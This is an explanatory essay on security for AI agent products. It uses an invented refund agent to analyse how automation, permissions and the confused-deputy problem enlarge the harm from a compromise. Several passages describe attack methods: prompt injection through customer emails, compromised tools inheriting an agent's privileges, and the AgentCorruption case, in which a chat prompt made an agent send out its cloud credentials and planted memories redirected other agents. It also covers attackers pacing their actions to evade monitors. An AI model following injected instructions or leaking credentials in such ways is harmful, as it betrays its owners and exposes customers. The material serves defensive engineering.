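# Security engineering for AI-powered products: why automation raises the harm from a compromised system

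## What an AI-powered product is made of and how it can be compromised

Security engineering means building systems that keep doing what their owners intend even when someone tries to make them do something else. One of its newer subjects is the AI-powered product, which is software made up of an AI model that makes some of the decisions and the ordinary code, data and accounts around that model. A few years ago, most such products answered questions in a chat window. Many now read incoming mail, query databases, change records and spend money, sometimes without a person watching. What an attacker gains by taking over one of these products depends on its parts, the accounts it runs under and how much it does on its own.

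The *refund agent* is an invented customer-support product that can serve as an example of AI-powered products in general. An online shop that sells kitchen goods uses it to read emails sent to the shop's support address, look up the orders they concern, issue refunds and reply. An *agent* is a product, or part of one, in which a model chooses and carries out actions, often over many steps.

### The parts

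An AI-powered product is built around a *large language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model here outputs only text, so other software has to open a mailbox or move money for it.

Each time the model runs, it receives one long stretch of text. Part of this is the developer's standing instructions, which set out the task, the tone and the rules. Under its instructions, the refund agent may refund up to $100 by itself and must pass larger claims to a member of staff. The rest is material to read, such as the shop's returns policy, the order record and the customer's email. The shop wrote the policy, but anyone could have written the email, and both reach the model in the same form. This allows *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model will read.

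*Tools* are functions the model can call to affect or query something outside itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides them into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The refund agent has two retrieval tools, for searching the shop's orders and checking a parcel's location with a courier company, and two execution tools, for issuing refunds and sending emails. *Memory* is what the product stores and gives back to the model later. Some products keep it only for a session, while the refund agent keeps notes on each customer indefinitely.

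Ordinary *connecting code* links all these parts. Engineers often call this code a harness, but usage varies. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explanatory piece from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates.

The product also needs a place to run and a way into other systems. It runs on rented servers under a *cloud account*, and it holds *credentials*, the secret keys or tokens that prove its identity to other services. The refund agent holds four:

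- a mailbox credential, for reading and sending mail from the support address;
- a database credential, which can read every customer's orders;
- a payment credential, which can refund any payment from the past year, up to the full price;
- a credential for the model itself, which a separate company hosts and charges for by use.

All four are in the shop's cloud account, along with the code, the memory and the logs. The $100 limit is only a sentence in the developer's instructions, and the payment company's system does not enforce it.

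Suppose a customer emails to say that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The connecting code combines the email with the instructions and any notes about the customer, and passes the text to the model. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the orders for the sender's address. The code recognises the format, runs the search with the database credential and adds the result to the text. The model then outputs a request for a $38 refund, which the code forwards to the payment company, and drafts an apology, which the code emails to the customer. In Anthropic's general description of this cycle, the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. The model has no direct access to the money; it only produces text requests, which ordinary software carries out using a valid key.

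### Vulnerability, compromise and the boundaries between them

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use. A *compromise* is the state in which an attacker controls some of what the product does or can read what it should keep secret. A product can have a vulnerability for years without being compromised. An attacker can also compromise a product without any flaw in its code, for example by persuading an engineer to reveal the cloud account's password. Compromises vary in severity, from a stranger getting the refund agent to reveal one customer's address to a stranger controlling the cloud account and being able to rewrite the code.

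A system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. The refund agent's attack surface includes the public mailbox, the courier's replies, the order records (where customers type their own names and delivery notes), the cloud account's login page, and every software library in the connecting code.

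A plain chatbot has far fewer points of attack. In Kim and colleagues' account, the only route of attack on one runs from the user's input to the model's output, whereas a system of several agents also exposes its shared memory, tools and surroundings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with its "Five Eyes" counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, also warns that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface. That is true almost by definition, but the number of components doesn't show how well each one is protected.

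Attackers also differ in their access to the system. Kim and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who can only plant material that the agent may later retrieve, from users, who can give the agent input directly, and insiders, who can access its components. For the refund agent, there is little difference between outsiders and users, because anyone can become a user by sending one email.

A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or requests need checking as they cross, because one side deserves less trust than the other. The obvious one here is between the public's emails and everything else. Another is between the courier's service and the shop's. A third, easier to miss, is between the model's output and the connecting code, because the output of a model that has just read a stranger's email may follow the stranger's instructions.

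The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical case similar to the refund agent. An organisation runs an agentic system that sorts support tickets and calls internal tools for account information. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then compromises the component. The organisation checks what crosses the trust boundary between the component and its own agent only once, and the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions. It can therefore call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check for every request. Weak separation between agents also lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

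Security specialists traditionally sort the damage from a compromise into losses of confidentiality, integrity, and availability. The US Code defines information security in terms of the same three properties.

- *Confidentiality*, or secrecy, means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits. The shop loses it when the refund agent mails one customer's home address to another.
- *Integrity* means guarding against improper modification or destruction. The shop loses it when someone marks an undelivered order as returned.
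- *Availability* means timely and reliable access. The shop loses it when someone sends 50,000 long emails overnight, uses up the budget for the model and leaves real customers waiting.

The legal wording concerns information, so it applies a little awkwardly to money. A refund to a thief counts as a loss of integrity because someone has improperly caused a change in the payment records.

### Degrees of automation

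The Five Eyes guidance distinguishes *generative* from *agentic* AI by how the output is used. Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video for a person to use or act on. Agentic AI adds connections to other software so that the system can plan and act without requiring human intervention. The same model can be used in both ways. Its use is generative when a shop clerk pastes an email into a chatbot and asks for a draft reply, and agentic once the shop connects the model to the refund tool and lets it act.

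Agentic systems can differ widely in how much they do alone, since a system that can act without a person need not do so every time. *Automation* here means the share of a task's steps that the product carries out without a person deciding or approving them. Four degrees of automation are enough for most purposes.

| Degree | Where the person comes in | How a refund would work |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | A person carries out every action | The product suggests a refund; a clerk pays it |
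| Acts after approval | A person agrees before each action | The product prepares the refund and pays once a clerk clicks "approve" |
| Acts, with later review | A person checks the record afterwards | The product pays at once; a clerk reads through the refunds the next morning |
| Acts unattended | No person has the job of checking | The product pays at once; nobody looks unless something else draws attention |

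Most products combine several of these degrees because their owners set the degree separately for each action. Anthropic lets users of its apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so Claude might read a calendar freely but need permission to send an invitation. A person can also approve a whole plan in advance rather than each step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend control points throughout the work: mandatory approval for decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Live monitoring, which has no row in the table, falls somewhere between approving actions and reviewing them later, depending on how closely the person is watching.

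The refund agent looks up orders, answers emails and pays refunds of up to $100 on its own. A clerk must approve larger refunds. The shop receives about 600 emails a day, and about 90% of refunds are within the limit, so for most customers no employee is involved.

How much a person supervises a system is separate from how much the model decides. Steele (2026), in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, describes a support product in which an agent reads a ticket, checks the account and classifies the problem. Fixed rules then send billing disputes to a person and routine requests to the right queue. Nobody watches each step, yet the model makes only one judgement and cannot choose what happens next. In the refund agent, the model chooses the steps. Kim and colleagues treat this choice of steps as one of seven dimensions along which a design can be more or less flexible. The refund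 agent is at the flexible end of four: it takes in text from anyone, the model sets the order of work, its actions change things in the outside world, and its memory lasts from one session to the next. It is more constrained in its tools, which are a fixed set, and in the sensitive data it can reach, which the shop chose in advance. Its interface is plain text, the simplest kind.

### How common unattended agents are in late 2026

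Large companies now commonly let agents finish small tasks on their own but seldom let them run critical work unsupervised. But nobody has counted unattended agents directly, and the published shares range from 7% to 59%, mostly because the surveys measure different things.

Surveys differ on how much autonomy companies give AI, and the higher figures come from a looser question. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 59% said their conversational AI and virtual agents could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The figure was 56% for robotic process automation, which includes a lot of software in which no model makes decisions. Both figures are also managers' beliefs about their own teams.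 The lower figures come from HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a 2026 survey of 505 executives at very large companies that used a five-step scale. Only 7% reported high autonomy in critical workflows and another 20% reported partial autonomy in selected processes, while 31% used AI to automate defined tasks under human oversight.

Other surveys fall between these two. Steele reports that 71% of 513 US managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees had agents in production in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, and that 57% used them in customer support. Among organisations using agents, only 30% said that the agents completed more than 60% of their tasks without a person. Zapier, which commissioned the survey, sells automation software and has no obvious reason to understate that number. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb,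 2026) examines a riskier permission, changing live systems without human review. Of 140 respondents in August, 27% already allowed it for some low-risk agents and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The sample is small and self-selected, so the sharp fall in enthusiasm it showed since July may not extend beyond the respondents.

Records of what people do are better evidence than what managers say, but the best public records come from a single company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that its customers' agents made around the start of the year. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversible actions include emailing a customer, which the refund agent does routinely. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no more than a few percent were for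 customer service.

In programming, at least, AI agents have since come to need human approval for fewer actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. From 14 August, an automated check replaced the requests by default on most individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. A user may still be present and able to interrupt the agent, but no person approves each action.

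Adoption is much lower outside large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents beyond pilots, compared with 22% of smaller ones. Both figures include supervised agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that 18% of all US firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Two-thirds of those firms used it only to augment tasks. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) found that 16% of people across 23 markets had, in the previous six months, used AI that acts without human intervention.

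## The argument that automation raises the harm from a compromise

Automating a task changes what an attacker gains by taking over the software that does it. The argument that this makes a compromise more harmful has three premises:

1. To do a task unattended, a product must hold standing permission for every step.
2. Removing people from the task removes the points at which someone would refuse or notice a wrong action, and software acts faster than people do.
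3. One product serves many users and feeds other systems.

The conclusion is that, other things equal, an attacker who compromises a more automated product can do more harm. That qualification matters because products differ in more than their share of unattended steps. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how groups of agents might escape civilian control, lists five dimensions of autonomy: how long tasks last, how many kinds of action are possible, how open the surroundings are, how much authority people delegate, and whether the agent can create further agents. It treats risk as the result of how these dimensions combine and mostly avoids a single scale.

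The fairest way to test the argument is therefore to compare the same product with and without a person approving its actions. Comparing the product with the employee it replaced is less precise, because the two may have quite different permissions.

### What the premises claim

Permission is *standing* when it stays valid until someone withdraws it. If a clerk approves each refund, the clerk can give permission each time. The refund agent answers mail at 3 a.m., when no clerk is working, so its payment credential has to work then too. An attacker who takes over the agent can use that credential. If the agent only drafted refunds, the attacker would have to get each false draft past a clerk. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, makes the same distinction. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users, but it needs tools that act to send an email or move cryptocurrency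 itself.

A product's *authority* is everything it can bring about, directly or by getting other components to act for it, so it includes more than the product's own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes counting the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence. This count is deliberately cautious and may overstate the agent's authority, because an agent cannot always command those it influences.

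The second premise is that people can refuse a harmful request or notice that something is wrong, and that they work more slowly than software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to files throughout a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A technician might have asked why the logs needed to be deleted.

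The lack of human review does more harm when a system acts quickly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early version of this point, warning that without a person involved, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, likewise says that agents pose heightened risks because people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. That passage is about malfunctions, but people have no more time to intervene when an attacker causes the failure.

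The third premise is that one compromise can affect many systems. A supplier may sell one product to hundreds of organisations, and *How are AI agents used?* warns that a single bad update to widely used agents could cause failures in many places at once. Inside one organisation, other software may act on the product's output without checking it.

All three premises appear in another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases. An organisation uses an agent to handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. It grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal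 because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies conclude that "increased autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws, misconfigurations and incomplete oversight". This conclusion applies to accidents as well as attacks. In the purchasing case, they attribute the amplified damage to excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. An organisation could correct all of these and leave the agent almost as autonomous as before, so the case is better evidence about how people commonly deploy autonomous agents than about autonomy itself.

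The conclusion rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, gives the design rule that "autonomy raises failure severity" and acknowledges that the rule is qualitative. According to the survey, the main damage at low autonomy is wasted time and bad advice, while at high autonomy it is unsafe changes, late reversals and actions that are hard to audit.

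Some statements of the argument go too far. A *blast radius* is the set of data, systems and people that an attacker can harm by compromising one component. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, says the blast radius of a successful prompt injection "expands exponentially" once developers give a model a command line, files and cloud services, but the three premises don't imply exponential growth. The survey also says that compromising a chatbot, unlike an agent, leads merely to toxic text. However, a chatbot that can read private documents can also leak them.

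### A simple model of the harm

A formula helps to show how much each premise contributes. This one is an illustration made for this text, and its figures are invented:

**harm = loss per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped × number of customer organisations affected**

The result applies up to any *hard limit*, a cap that an attacker in control of the product cannot lift. The first premise concerns the loss per action, because permissions determine what each action can do. The second concerns the number of actions per hour and the hours until someone stops them, and the third concerns the number of organisations.

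Suppose an attacker hijacks a clerk's account at the shop and issues refunds at the clerk's usual pace, or hijacks the refund agent instead. The shop takes four hours to notice in both cases.

| Case | Loss per refund | Refunds per hour | Hours | Shops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's account | $100 | 20 | 4 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Refund agent, no hard limit | $100 | 1,800 | 4 | 1 | $720,000 |
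| Refund agent, limit of $5,000 an hour | $100 | 50 | 4 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Same agent at 50 shops, no hard limit | $100 | 1,800 | 4 | 50 | $36,000,000 |

The agent loses 90 times as much as the clerk's account only because it issues refunds 90 times as fast. The hourly limit removes about 97% of that loss without making the agent any harder to hijack. The payment company has to enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls the agent can ignore its instructions, including the $100 ceiling, and refund each order in full.

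In this model, even a careless approver reduces the loss, because approval slows the attack. A clerk who clicks "approve" every 30 seconds without reading catches nothing, but only 120 refunds an hour get through. The four-hour loss is then $48,000, a fifteenth of the loss with no approver.

The comparison with the clerk's account is weaker than it looks, because twenty refunds an hour is the clerk's working pace, and an intruder with the clerk's password could run a script. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes intruders using AI-driven tools to work faster and at larger scale, with the same techniques and against the same vulnerabilities as before. Unless something limits the clerk's account to a human pace, much of the 90-fold gap disappears. The comparison between an agent that needs approval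 and one that does not is stronger, because the approval step makes the attacker wait for a person.

The factors also depend on one another. The refund agent normally handles about 25 emails an hour, so the shop might notice 1,800 refunds an hour within minutes. A patient attacker would issue 20 an hour, close to the normal workload, and would reach the same $720,000 in 15 days if nobody looked. The hourly limit has a similar weakness because it caps the rate but not the total. An attacker who stayed at the limit would reach $720,000 in six days.

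The loss per action is also uncertain. Refunds usually go back to the card used for the purchase, so a thief profits only from refunds to cards the thief controls. The shop might recover some of the other refunds from honest customers, though this would take staff time and lose some goodwill.

Other harms don't fit the formula. A single database query might copy every customer's orders, in which case the number of actions per hour hardly matters. Money can't properly measure the harm done when a violent former partner learns someone's new address. Some actions are harmful only in combination, a danger that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) raises for agents generally. Looking up an order and sending an email are each harmless alone, but together they can give a stranger a customer's address. The harm may also continue after the shop has stopped the attack, if the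 attacker has left false notes in the agent's memory.

### A published scoring system

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software-security guidance, quantifies the argument in its scoring system for agents. The system starts from the standard severity score for a software flaw, which runs from 0 to 10, and adds to it based on what the surrounding agent can do. OWASP calls these capabilities a "force multiplier". Its example is a flaw that lets an attacker read a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

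An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, tools, persistent memory and contact with other agents. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The uplift is:

**uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

In one of OWASP's examples, a message to a customer-facing agent sends other agents further along the chain into error states. The flaw has a base score of 7.1, and its factors sum to 8. The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, which corresponds to a flaw with a working demonstration. The uplift is therefore 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 2.25, which brings the total to 9.4 after rounding and moves the flaw from "high" to "critical". A last step multiplies the total by a factor between 0.67 and 1, depending on the strength of the protections in place.

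Autonomy has a modest effect on this score. For a flaw with a base score of 6, changing an agent from always supervised to fully unattended, with no other change, adds only about 0.4 points, because OWASP adds its ten factors with equal weight, whereas the harm formula multiplies its factors. OWASP also warns that its scores rank flaws by severity but do not measure the differences between them, so a step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same increase in damage as a step from 9 to 10. It set the 0.67 floor by consensus and expects to revise it as organisations report results. The system is a reasonable way to decide which flaw to fix first, but it is not evidence that automation multiplies harm by any particular amount.

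An agent's authority sets a ceiling on the impact of a flaw, so OWASP's contrast with traditional software also needs correcting. OWASP says that in traditional software, the application's permissions set a fixed ceiling. The refund agent has a ceiling too, since it cannot get the shop's warehouse opened if none of its credentials, and nobody it can write to, will open it. But an agent makes it easier for an attacker to reach the ceiling, because the model can work out the intermediate steps.

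### Harm per compromise and total risk

This argument concerns the harm once a compromise has happened. NIST defines risk more broadly, as typically a function of an event's potential adverse impacts and its likelihood. A product can therefore carry less risk even if each compromise does more harm, provided attackers succeed less often.

For example, suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 5% chance each year of hijacking a given clerk's account and a 1% chance of hijacking the refund agent. The expected annual loss is then $400 for the clerk's account, $7,200 for the agent without a hard limit, and $200 for the agent with the $5,000 hourly limit. With the limit, a compromise of the agent still costs the shop two and a half times as much as a compromise of the clerk's account, but the expected loss is half as large. If the agent lets the shop close ten clerks' accounts,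 automation reduces the expected loss even more.

The refund agent may well be more likely to be compromised than the clerk's account, because anyone can email it and each component that comes with automation adds to the attack surface. Without a limit, the agent would have to be 90 times less likely to be hijacked than the clerk's account for the expected losses to match. The argument about harm does not show which is riskier overall, so anyone who uses it against automation in general needs separate evidence about likelihood.

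### Objections

People can also be deceived and bribed. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) puts worldwide losses from social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into harmful actions, at over $10 billion a year. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) argues that agents browsing the web are equally vulnerable, because they interact with pages much as people do. Agents sometimes resist, as in a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) where two agents received an email claiming that someone had compromised their owners' accounts. Both recognised the trick and refused to comply. But they mostly reinforced each other's view and never seriously considered that the claim might be true, so the test is weak evidence of good judgement.

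This objection is mainly about how likely a trick is to work. If clerks are as gullible as agents, automation does not raise that likelihood, but it can still increase the harm a successful trick does. Copies of one model are also more alike than clerks are, so an email that fools the refund agent will probably work again at every shop that uses the same product.

The objection limits the conclusion where employees hold great authority. A finance director who sends $2 million to a false supplier loses nearly three times as much in one transfer as the refund agent does in four hours. The objection also weakens the second premise, since an attacker may fool the approver along with the agent. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes how people who delegate work to an agent stop asking "Is this safe?" and start asking "Is this done?" They are suspicious of a stranger's email, but a false claim from their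 own agent seems to come from a trusted partner. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved more than 90% of the permission requests they saw, perhaps because most requests were fine or because few people looked hard. Approval then protects less than the argument assumes, though it still slows an attacker.

A different objection defeats the conclusion in some cases, because automation can hold less authority than the employee it replaces. A clerk's account typically covers all of the clerk's duties, while a script needs permission for only one. Suppose a script refunds parcels the courier has marked as lost, up to $40 each and 30 a day. If the payment company enforces both limits, an attacker who controls the script can take at most $1,200 a day, compared with $8,000 in four hours from the clerk's account. The harm falls even though the script is completely unattended and the first premise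 is true of it. But if the limits exist only in the script's own code, an attacker who takes over the server can steal the credential and ignore them.

The script follows *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its present task needs. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends splitting an agent's work into small tasks with minimal privileges, "just as we would do when working with corruptible humans". The rule is harder to apply to a flexible agent, because its owner cannot predict every step it may take. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that tighter bounds on autonomy limit the blast radius but make the agent less adaptable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. That advice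 fits the objection well, since many tasks that people give to agents may need only a script.

Automation also speeds up detection and repair. Software can watch every refund as it happens, which no clerk could do, and the agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. By the harm formula, the shop loses $3,000 a minute at 1,800 refunds an hour, so a monitor would have to cut off the refund agent within 2 minutes and 40 seconds to hold the loss to the clerk's $8,000. A machine can easily act that fast if it recognises the attack. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* points out that designs that rely on monitoring instead of tight bounds assume timely detection. An attacker who keeps to 20 refunds an hour is trying to avoid being detected in time.

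Automated defence creates a similar problem. It helps defenders work at the scale and speed of modern systems, but it can make changes before anyone properly understands what is happening, which *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls a paradox of autonomy. An attacker who fooled a monitor with the power to suspend accounts could shut down the shop's refunds for a day. People therefore still need a plan for taking over. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents.

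Fast defence defeats the argument's conclusion when a monitor outside the attacker's control can stop the product quickly and the shop can reverse what the product did, such as making a wrong entry in the order records. It only limits that conclusion when the first action completes the harm, such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger, because the shop cannot take the address back.

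## Permissions: what an attacker inherits from the product

An attacker who takes over a product can do whatever the product can do, so the harm depends heavily on the access its owner gave it. Engineers describe that access with four easily confused terms: permission, authority, least privilege and blast radius.

### Permission and authority

A *permission* is a rule that lets a given account perform a specific action on a specific resource. For instance, the payment company's system lets the refund agent's account refund the shop's payments. Cloud systems usually bundle permissions into a *role*, which a program takes on when it runs. An engineer can open the settings and list every permission a product has.

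Authority is wider than permission because it includes what the product can get others to do. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper cancels an invoice whenever a request arrives from the support email address. The refund agent has no permission in the invoicing system, but it has the authority to cancel invoices, and so does anyone who controls it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes a similar case, in which an agent cannot open sensitive data but approves other people's requests to open it. Someone who checked only the agent's own access to data would miss its ability to grant access to others.

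No settings page lists a product's authority, and calculating it is hard. The same paper recalls a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman: it is generally difficult to decide whether an account could ever acquire a given right, unless designers restrict how rights can change. The paper therefore settles for a cautious estimate. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the link spans enough of the organisation. To measure the span, it places every resource on a tree with the whole company at the top, and calculates for any two resources:

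**distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)**

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company, 1 for a division). F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

The refund agent, for example, keeps notes on customers. Suppose a purchasing agent reads those notes to spot faulty stock and can also read the supplier contracts. The notes belong to the support division and the contracts to the purchasing division, so D is 0. With a multiplier of 1.5, the distance is 0.75. Two resources within one division can never be more than 0.25 apart. If the security team sets its threshold at 0.5, the link counts, and the estimate of the refund agent's reach includes everything the purchasing agent can do. An attacker who planted false complaints in the notes might get the shop to drop a supplier.

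### Blast radius and least privilege

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* calls its distance a "compositional blast radius". That distance cannot measure harm, because it is zero for any two actions on the same resource, even if one reads the resource and the other deletes it. A blast radius usually means everything an attacker can harm from one compromised component, so it depends on where the attacker starts. If the shop has 300,000 customers on file, the refund agent's parts compare as follows.

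| Compromised component | Blast radius |
|---|---|
| Courier-tracking tool | The parcels it looks up, and anything its false replies can lead the agent to do |
| Database credential | The orders and addresses of 300,000 customers |
| Payment credential | Every payment from the past year |
| Cloud account | All of the above, with the code, the memory and the logs |

The principle of least privilege, which computer scientists formalised in the 1970s, limits a component's permissions to those its task requires. The refund agent only needs to refund up to $100 on orders that customers complain about, but its payment credential allows far more. An attacker who compromises the agent can use these extra permissions, which don't benefit the shop.

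A product can follow the rule and still have a large blast radius. An agent that pays all of a company's suppliers may hold only the permissions it needs, yet an attacker who compromises it may be able to empty the company's bank account. The harm from a compromise thus comes from both the permissions the task requires and any excess permissions. The first premise of the argument, that an unattended product needs standing permission for every step, explains only the permissions the task requires.

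### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case on a computer that many customers shared. The computer's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to files in a system folder because it kept statistics there. Customers could also choose a file where the compiler would write debugging notes. One customer chose the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote its notes over the billing records.

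Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler had worked as its programmers intended. It was acting for both the customer who ran it and the operators who owned the folder, and it could not keep their permissions separate. If it had tried to open the debugging file with only the customer's permissions, the operating system would have blocked it.

The refund agent also acts for two parties, the shop and whoever sends the email. It is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because the compiler received the file name separately from its own code, while the model receives the shop's rules and the sender's request as a single block of text and has to determine from the wording which to follow.

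The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of a confused deputy, in which an attacker who has compromised a minor tool uses crafted requests to make a purchasing agent approve payments and change contracts. The attacker can therefore do as much harm as the agent's authority allows, a risk that nobody would see by checking only the tool's own permissions.

One defence is to give a deputy no more power than those who instruct it. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to give an agent's role no more privileges than the accounts that can call the agent. An account that tricks such an agent gains no new powers. However, the account that calls the refund agent is probably the shop's own mail server, while the request comes from a stranger who is not allowed to issue refunds.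 The shop uses the agent to issue refunds for such people, and an agent that serves the public nearly always needs some power that the public lacks. This is good support for the first premise, because even a perfectly configured refund agent has a power that an attacker could misuse.

AWS's guidance also has a section on preventing confused deputies, but it addresses a narrower problem by having customers limit which AWS resources may take on an agent's role. This limit doesn't stop an agent with a legitimate role from following instructions in a stranger's message.

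### AgentCorruption

In the purchasing case, the attacker has to work through the agent, but an attacker who obtains the agent's credentials can act without it. Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, and published the attack on 8 October 2026 under the name AgentCorruption. According to the summaries in Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, a single prompt to a public agent exposed the agent's cloud identity and program files, and the agent's default role then became an entry point to the entire AWS region, a group of data centres in one part of the world.

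*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the research, explains the steps of the attack. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from all the others. Inside it, a *metadata service* provides temporary credentials for the agent's role, which let the agent's code use other AWS services. The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to get those credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The agent was a confused deputy because it used its access to an internal service on behalf of a stranger.

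The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the researchers could continue from their own computer. A person approving the agent's actions might have stopped the original request, but approval doesn't cover what an attacker does elsewhere with a stolen credential.

The role then determined what the researchers could reach. The default role covered every AgentCore agent the customer had in the same account and region. Cornelißen points out that a narrow role would have confined the damage to one agent, and the last column of the table shows how it would have limited each permission.

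| What the default role allowed | What the researchers did | What a role for one agent would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing logs | Found every agent and memory store in the region | This agent's own log and memory store |
| Downloading program files | Copied the source code of all the agents | This agent's code |
| Calling agents | Used internal agents that were never meant to be public | No other agents |
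| Reading conversations | Read the private chats of all users | Chats with this agent |
| Adding and deleting conversation records | Altered chat histories and long-term memories | This agent's memory |
| Fetching stored secrets | Took the keys to connected services | This agent's keys |

The access to memory was especially damaging because its effects could outlast the stolen credentials, which expired after some hours. The researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memories directing those agents to fetch instructions from an attacker's web page before every answer. A user would go on talking to what looked like a trusted company agent.

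In this attack, the researchers took the credential out of the virtual machine, and other parts of AWS accepted it. They did not need to break AWS's promise that code in one machine cannot escape into another. Isolating the computer that an agent runs on therefore does little to contain an attacker if the agent's role grants access to much more than that computer.

Even if the refund agent ran on AgentCore with a role limited to that agent, an attacker who obtained its credentials might read its chats with every customer and take the keys to the payment system.

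### What was new about the attack

Cornelißen considers only the first step new, because a sentence in a chat was enough to obtain the credentials. Cloud engineers had known the rest of the pattern for years. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, a blog post by another security company, says that gaining extra privileges through AWS accounts that belong to programs "is nothing new".

Researchers had already described most of the later steps on AgentCore itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported to AWS on 17 November 2025 that a toolkit for setting up AgentCore agents created roles with very broad permissions. Unit 42 called the result "Agent God Mode". These roles may not be identical to the one Zenity studied, but they allowed many of the same actions.

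Its findings also show how permissions combine. The toolkit's role let an agent read the memories of every other agent in the account, but only if the attacker knew the long identifier of each memory store. The same role let the agent download the other agents' program files, which contained those identifiers. Either permission might look tolerable if reviewed alone. The role also let an agent run code through AWS code interpreters, separate components with their own roles. If one of those roles was more powerful than the agent's, the agent could do things its own role didn't permit.

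An attacker may not need the chat either. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in AWS's development kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's environment and reach its AWS credentials. A narrow role limits the damage however the attacker gets in. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes research on Google's AI platform in which an attacker with a single editing permission could create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over all the others in its project.

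### AWS's response

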